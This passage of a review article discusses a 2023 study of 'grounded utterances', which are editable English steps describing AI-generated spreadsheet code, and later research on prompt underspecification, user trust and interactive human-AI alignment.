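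The experiment did not directly test whether the steps taught people to write better requests. A test could have removed the steps after a few tasks and checked whether the grounded group then wrote better first requests than the others. The closest evidence is that the grounded group needed the most requests on the houses task, which came last. The tasks differed too much for this to measure learning, but it gives no sign that people were quickly becoming more efficient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single session cannot reveal long-term effects, and that an advantage might fade or grow with weeks of use.

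It is also uncertain how far the results apply to people with no training. Of the 24 participants, 14 described themselves as moderately or highly experienced programmers, and only three had little or no programming experience. Some made sense of phrases like "select rows where" by comparing the steps to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The researchers argue that some findings may carry over to non-programmers because nobody had to read or write code. They also found no significant difference between the questionnaire answers of more and less experienced participants, but the questionnaires did not measure how well anyone understood the steps.

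### Trust without a test of accuracy

Liu and colleagues conclude that grounded utterances increased trust and confidence. Several participants said the steps made the results easier to believe, and P24 expected to worry less with continued use. But the paper gives no matching interview counts for the ungrounded group, so the evidence that the grounded group became more confident than the other is weak.

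More trust is useful only if people place it in the right answers. The researchers could have tested whether participants did so by showing them both correct and incorrect results and recording which ones they accepted. A fair test would include ambiguous steps like P26's.

Users can also miss an error when the steps describe the program accurately. *Inspection Tools for End User Programming in Spreadsheets* (2023), which presents ColDeco, a tool for checking AI-generated calculations, makes this point about grounded abstraction matching. The technique helps users confirm that the model has interpreted their request correctly, but does not necessarily help when the intended method behaves unexpectedly on their data. For example, a user might intend to count an astronaut's missions by counting the commas in a list and adding one. The steps would describe this method correctly, but if the list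 ended with a stray comma, the program would count one mission too many.

A careful person might find that comma by eye in a table of 23 astronauts. Liu and colleagues kept the tables small because larger ones would have made debugging harder and obscured the effect of grounding. Participants expected the steps to be most valuable in large tables, but a mistake that the steps do not reveal would also be hardest to find there.

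## Reception, later evidence and the wider question of telling a model what one wants

*What It Wants Me To Say* received an honorable mention at CHI and, according to the public research index OpenAlex, had 113 citations by June 2026. Some later papers cite it as one of many attempts to teach people how to prompt, and others as a design to improve on. One group of researchers used it to illustrate what AI alignment could mean in everyday software. Several of the studies discussed below measured things the paper left out, such as how many answers people got right and whether their requests failed because of wording, but none repeated its 24-participant experiment.

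### Editable steps in later systems

A month after the conference, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented STEPS, a similar system for querying databases, in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*. A model turns the user's question into an SQL query, and fixed rules translate each clause of the query into an English step that the user can edit. The main difference is that Codex wrote a whole new program after every edit, whereas STEPS rewrites only the clause behind the edited step, so the parts that the user left alone mostly stay as they were. If the user has only swapped one column name for another, the software makes the same swap in the query without calling a model.

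Tian and colleagues compared STEPS with two older tools. Each of their 24 participants had ten minutes per tool to work on eight tasks. Ten participants had never used SQL, and only four were fluent in it.

| Tool | How users correct a query | Tasks finished (average) | Tasks finished correctly (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | Edit English steps | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| DIY | Choose alternatives from drop-down menus | 5.4 | 3.5 |
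| MISP | Answer yes-or-no questions | 3.0 | 1.7 |

This is better evidence for editable steps than the 2023 experiment provides, because it is based on counts of correct answers and the differences are large. But both rival tools limited users to corrections the software offered, so the result does not show that editing steps works better than typing "no, use the other column" into a chat. Even with STEPS, about one in seven finished tasks was wrong, so people sometimes accepted a faulty query despite having a description of it in front of them.

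Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), a team that included three of the 2023 paper's seven authors, published a comparison with chat in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They criticised grounded utterances for hiding the model's reasoning. The steps describe the finished program, and users have to work out why the model wrote it that way. The team thought this might be acceptable for a spreadsheet formula but doubted that it would suit longer analyses. They built two systems, Stepwise and Phasewise, in which the model also listed its assumptions about the data and users could edit them. Stepwise showed the assumptions and code for one step at a time, while Phasewise showed all the assumptions, then a plan, then the code.

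Eighteen people proficient in Python used both systems and a chat version similar to ChatGPT's data analysis feature. The researchers chose tasks the model had failed in every trial run, so accepting its first answer was always a mistake. One task asked for Nivea's five best-rated products, and the model failed to account for the several Nivea sub-brands in the table.

Participants felt more in control with the editable assumptions, and found it easier to step in when something went wrong and to verify the results. However, the time they took did not differ significantly between versions, and they completed nearly all the tasks with each one. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while an error remained, and the experimenter had to give a hint. They needed 13 hints with the chat version, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, a difference that could easily be chance (p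 = 0.61).

These results are a reason for caution about the trust that Liu and colleagues reported, because people can find a system easier to check without catching significantly more of its mistakes. The study was small and there were hints of improvement, so editable assumptions may still help somewhat. But the feeling of control is much better established than any gain in accuracy.

A more recent experiment suggests that many corrections do not need English. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, studied 18 people, mostly data journalists, who were making interactive maps. In one version of the software, participants could change a map with buttons and sliders or by typing a request to GPT-5. They made only 6.14% of their edits by typing. With the controls in view, they could look for the one they needed instead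 of working out how to describe the edit. They used prompts mainly to repeat a tedious edit many times, or when they did not know which control to use.

The software translated each prompt into the same kinds of edit that the buttons produced, so the prompt's effects appeared in the controls. Ziegler and colleagues found that the controls also influenced how people phrased their prompts. Like grounded utterances, the buttons showed people what the system could do and what to call it. This works because map-making has a fairly settled set of operations, so designers can build controls for them. Participants also had a fixed target, and people who are still exploring their data might type more.

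### Missing words or missing information

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether beginners' prompts fail because beginners do not know technical terms such as "string" or because they leave out information the model needs. They used 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written for a Codex model after a single programming course. The students saw a few inputs with their correct outputs and had to describe the function that would produce them.

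To test vocabulary, the researchers replaced technical terms in the prompts with other words that students use, and vice versa, changing nothing else. They then had two versions of a newer model, Llama 3.1, write code from the original and altered prompts. Replacing students' words with technical terms did not reliably improve the results. Some replacements in the other direction made them worse, particularly when the new word had a different technical meaning. For example, calling a list a "set" made failure more likely, because a set is a separate type of data in Python.

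To test the role of information, experienced teachers identified the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each problem should contain. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they had all the clues and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. One student described how to total a grocery bill and add sales tax, but didn't mention rounding. For one of the examples, this gives 15.4401 instead of the correct 15.44. The student saw the failed test, added a sentence about two decimal places, and succeeded.

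Many students did not find the missing fact. Some kept changing the prompt and getting a wrong result they had already seen. Students who got into such a loop eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Three-quarters of the edits inside the loops added no new clue. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a loop, 33 did so when the student added a clue or gave more detail about an existing one.

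The evidence on vocabulary is stronger than the evidence on information, because the researchers changed the words themselves and observed the effect, but did not test adding missing clues in the same way. Students who included every clue may also have written better prompts in other respects. The teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some of the gap between 86% and 40% results from how the clues were chosen.

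Lucchetti and colleagues conclude that suggesting alternative wording is unlikely to help students much. This weakens one argument for grounded utterances, that users benefit from picking up phrases such as "select rows where". It does not refute abstraction matching, which also concerns how detailed a request is. The most common repairs in the 2023 experiment were naming columns and explaining the calculation, both of which added information. The steps may be useful mostly for showing people which information the model lacked or misread.

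### Requirements that nobody states

Liu, by then at Google DeepMind, returned to the subject of missing information as a co-author of *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of underspecified prompts. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, then checked how often the models' answers met each one.

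Models often supplied what the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did well on common formatting preferences, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), but much worse on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%).

These guesses were also unstable. When developers updated a model, its performance on an unstated requirement was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% as its performance on a stated one. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to answer the same prompt with text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

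Stating every requirement in the prompt made models less likely, on average, to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, and the models seem to have neglected others. Yang and colleagues got better results with software that searched for a useful subset of requirements to state and left out much of what the model would do anyway.

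They were mainly concerned with developers, whose prompts have to work for many users and situations. They considered underspecification less serious for someone who needs one good answer and can try again. Most participants in the spreadsheet experiment fit that description. But anyone who saves successful steps and runs them on next month's table, perhaps with an updated model, is in much the same position as a developer.

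A grounded utterance can help with some kinds of underspecification but not others. Suppose an estate agent asks for "the new houses" and the model interprets this as houses built after 2000. The step will include the year, so the agent can see the interpretation and correct it. But if the table also includes houses that have already been sold, and neither the request nor the program excludes them, no step will mention sales. The agent would have to notice the omission from a description that is accurate and looks complete.

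The student's grocery bill is a similar case. A description of the first program would have listed the multiplications and the addition, with nothing about rounding. An example with a known answer exposed the omission. For requirements that neither side has mentioned, a few such examples may be more useful than a better description. Editable assumptions could also help, since they can cover matters that the code does not show, but a model can list only the assumptions it identifies.

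### How the paper became an example of alignment

Liu and colleagues wrote about usability and did not present their work as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, made that connection. They were interested in a single person using an AI system for a particular task, and distinguished three things on which the two need to align:

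- *Specification alignment* is agreement on what the system should produce. It includes clearing up ambiguous requests and helping the user understand what the system can do.
- *Process alignment* is agreement on how the system should produce it, which requires some way for the user to see and influence the method.
- *Evaluation alignment* means that the user can check the result and, ideally, understand it.

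Terry and colleagues used the spreadsheet prototype as a case study and found that its steps served all three purposes. They show how the system interpreted the request, let the user change the method, and help the user understand the output. The researchers called the steps a "surrogate process", a simplified version of the system's process that people can control more easily than the real one. The term fits because the steps played no part in how Codex arrived at its program.

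Terry and colleagues' framework also exposes a limit of the prototype, which acts first and describes its interpretation later. That order is efficient when the result is a new column the user can delete, but they argue that the user should be able to confirm the interpretation before an action that is costly, dangerous or irreversible. A system allowed to overwrite data or send messages would need to show its steps before running them.

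This is a narrow sense of alignment. Terry and colleagues set aside deceptive systems and systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, and an accurate description of a short program would not reveal a model's broader goals. But the narrow sense matters to how developers test AI. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) builds on the same three categories to argue that tests of a model's answers miss failures that arise when people use it. For example, a model might answer correctly but give people no way to verify the answer.

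Terry and colleagues also say specification alignment can be bidirectional, meaning that the system adapts to the user's intent and the user learns what the system can do. In 2025, Liu helped organise a workshop on bidirectional human-AI alignment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and a session on it at CHI. Grounded utterances fit this idea well because the user corrects the system's interpretation and may learn the system's language while doing so.

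### Who should adapt to whom

It is debatable whether users should have to learn that language. The case for teaching them is that knowing the keywords gives them control, because they can predict what a request will do. P26, a participant in the 2023 experiment, said that even without knowing which Excel functions to use, they could now say what they wanted in English and "make sure to hit those keywords". But that knowledge has limits. P26 was also the participant whose parentheses disappeared from an ambiguous step.

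The opposing argument is that people came to analyse a table, so the system should do the translating. Some participants in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues disliked the structured editing for this reason. P8 found the chat version easier to direct in ordinary language, and said editing steps felt like "trying to change the syntax of the AI". P4 found chat more predictable because they already knew how a prompt would affect the result.

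One way to move the burden off the user is to give the model a vocabulary suited to the task, like the small tile-laying language in *From Abstraction to Action*. Its ready-made operations for shapes and positions helped models follow instructions like "a blue flower", which stands for an arrangement of seven tiles. The people giving the instructions did not have to learn the language. It helped most when instructions were abstract and made little difference when they were explicit. However, it took human effort to design, and languages that models devised themselves worked less well.

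The system should probably do most of the work of handling imprecise wording, since the experiments suggest that models can increasingly cope with it. But it cannot decide for the user what the user wants. A model can interpret "new" as built after 2000, but only the agent knows whether that is right, and the agent may have to see that interpretation before forming an opinion.

### Better models and vendor dialects

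Liu and colleagues predicted that abstraction matching and the related problems of explanation and trust were "unlikely to disappear with better performance". They reasoned that as models improve, people will use them for more complex and riskier work. That reasoning makes the forecast hard to refute, because some difficulty will always remain if the tasks keep getting harder. A fairer test is whether better models reduce these problems on tasks of the same difficulty.

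The forecast holds up only in part on that test. Yang and colleagues found that o3-mini, a reasoning model, guessed about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama 3.3 did. In *From Abstraction to Action*, a score of 1 means a perfect copy of the picture, and people scored 0.82. The special language still raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.77 to 0.83 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.75 to 0.85, with both models at their high reasoning settings. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the benefit of the special language may well be smaller now.

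The part of the forecast about trust has proved more accurate. People still accepted wrong answers from STEPS and from the systems with editable assumptions, and they have less reason to check a model that is right more often. None of these studies tested the assistants now built into commercial spreadsheets, so they do not show how much difficulty ordinary users have with those assistants.

In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues also warned that natural-language systems might develop "dialects". They noticed that a single grounded utterance could change how a participant phrased later requests, and that people quickly formed their own styles. If every company translated code into English in its own way, someone might learn one style for a spreadsheet and another for a database, and confuse them. Grounded utterances would add to the problem because they teach people one translator's phrases.

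Later evidence suggests that differences in vocabulary may be less troublesome than they feared. Both Llama models that Lucchetti and colleagues tested, for example, handled a range of ways to refer to a function's input. Differences in what models do without being asked look more serious, and they arise between versions of the same product as well as between companies. A familiar request may still work in a new tool but give a different result, because the new model fills in missing details differently. A direct test would have people learn to use one company's assistant and then give them the same tasks with another's.
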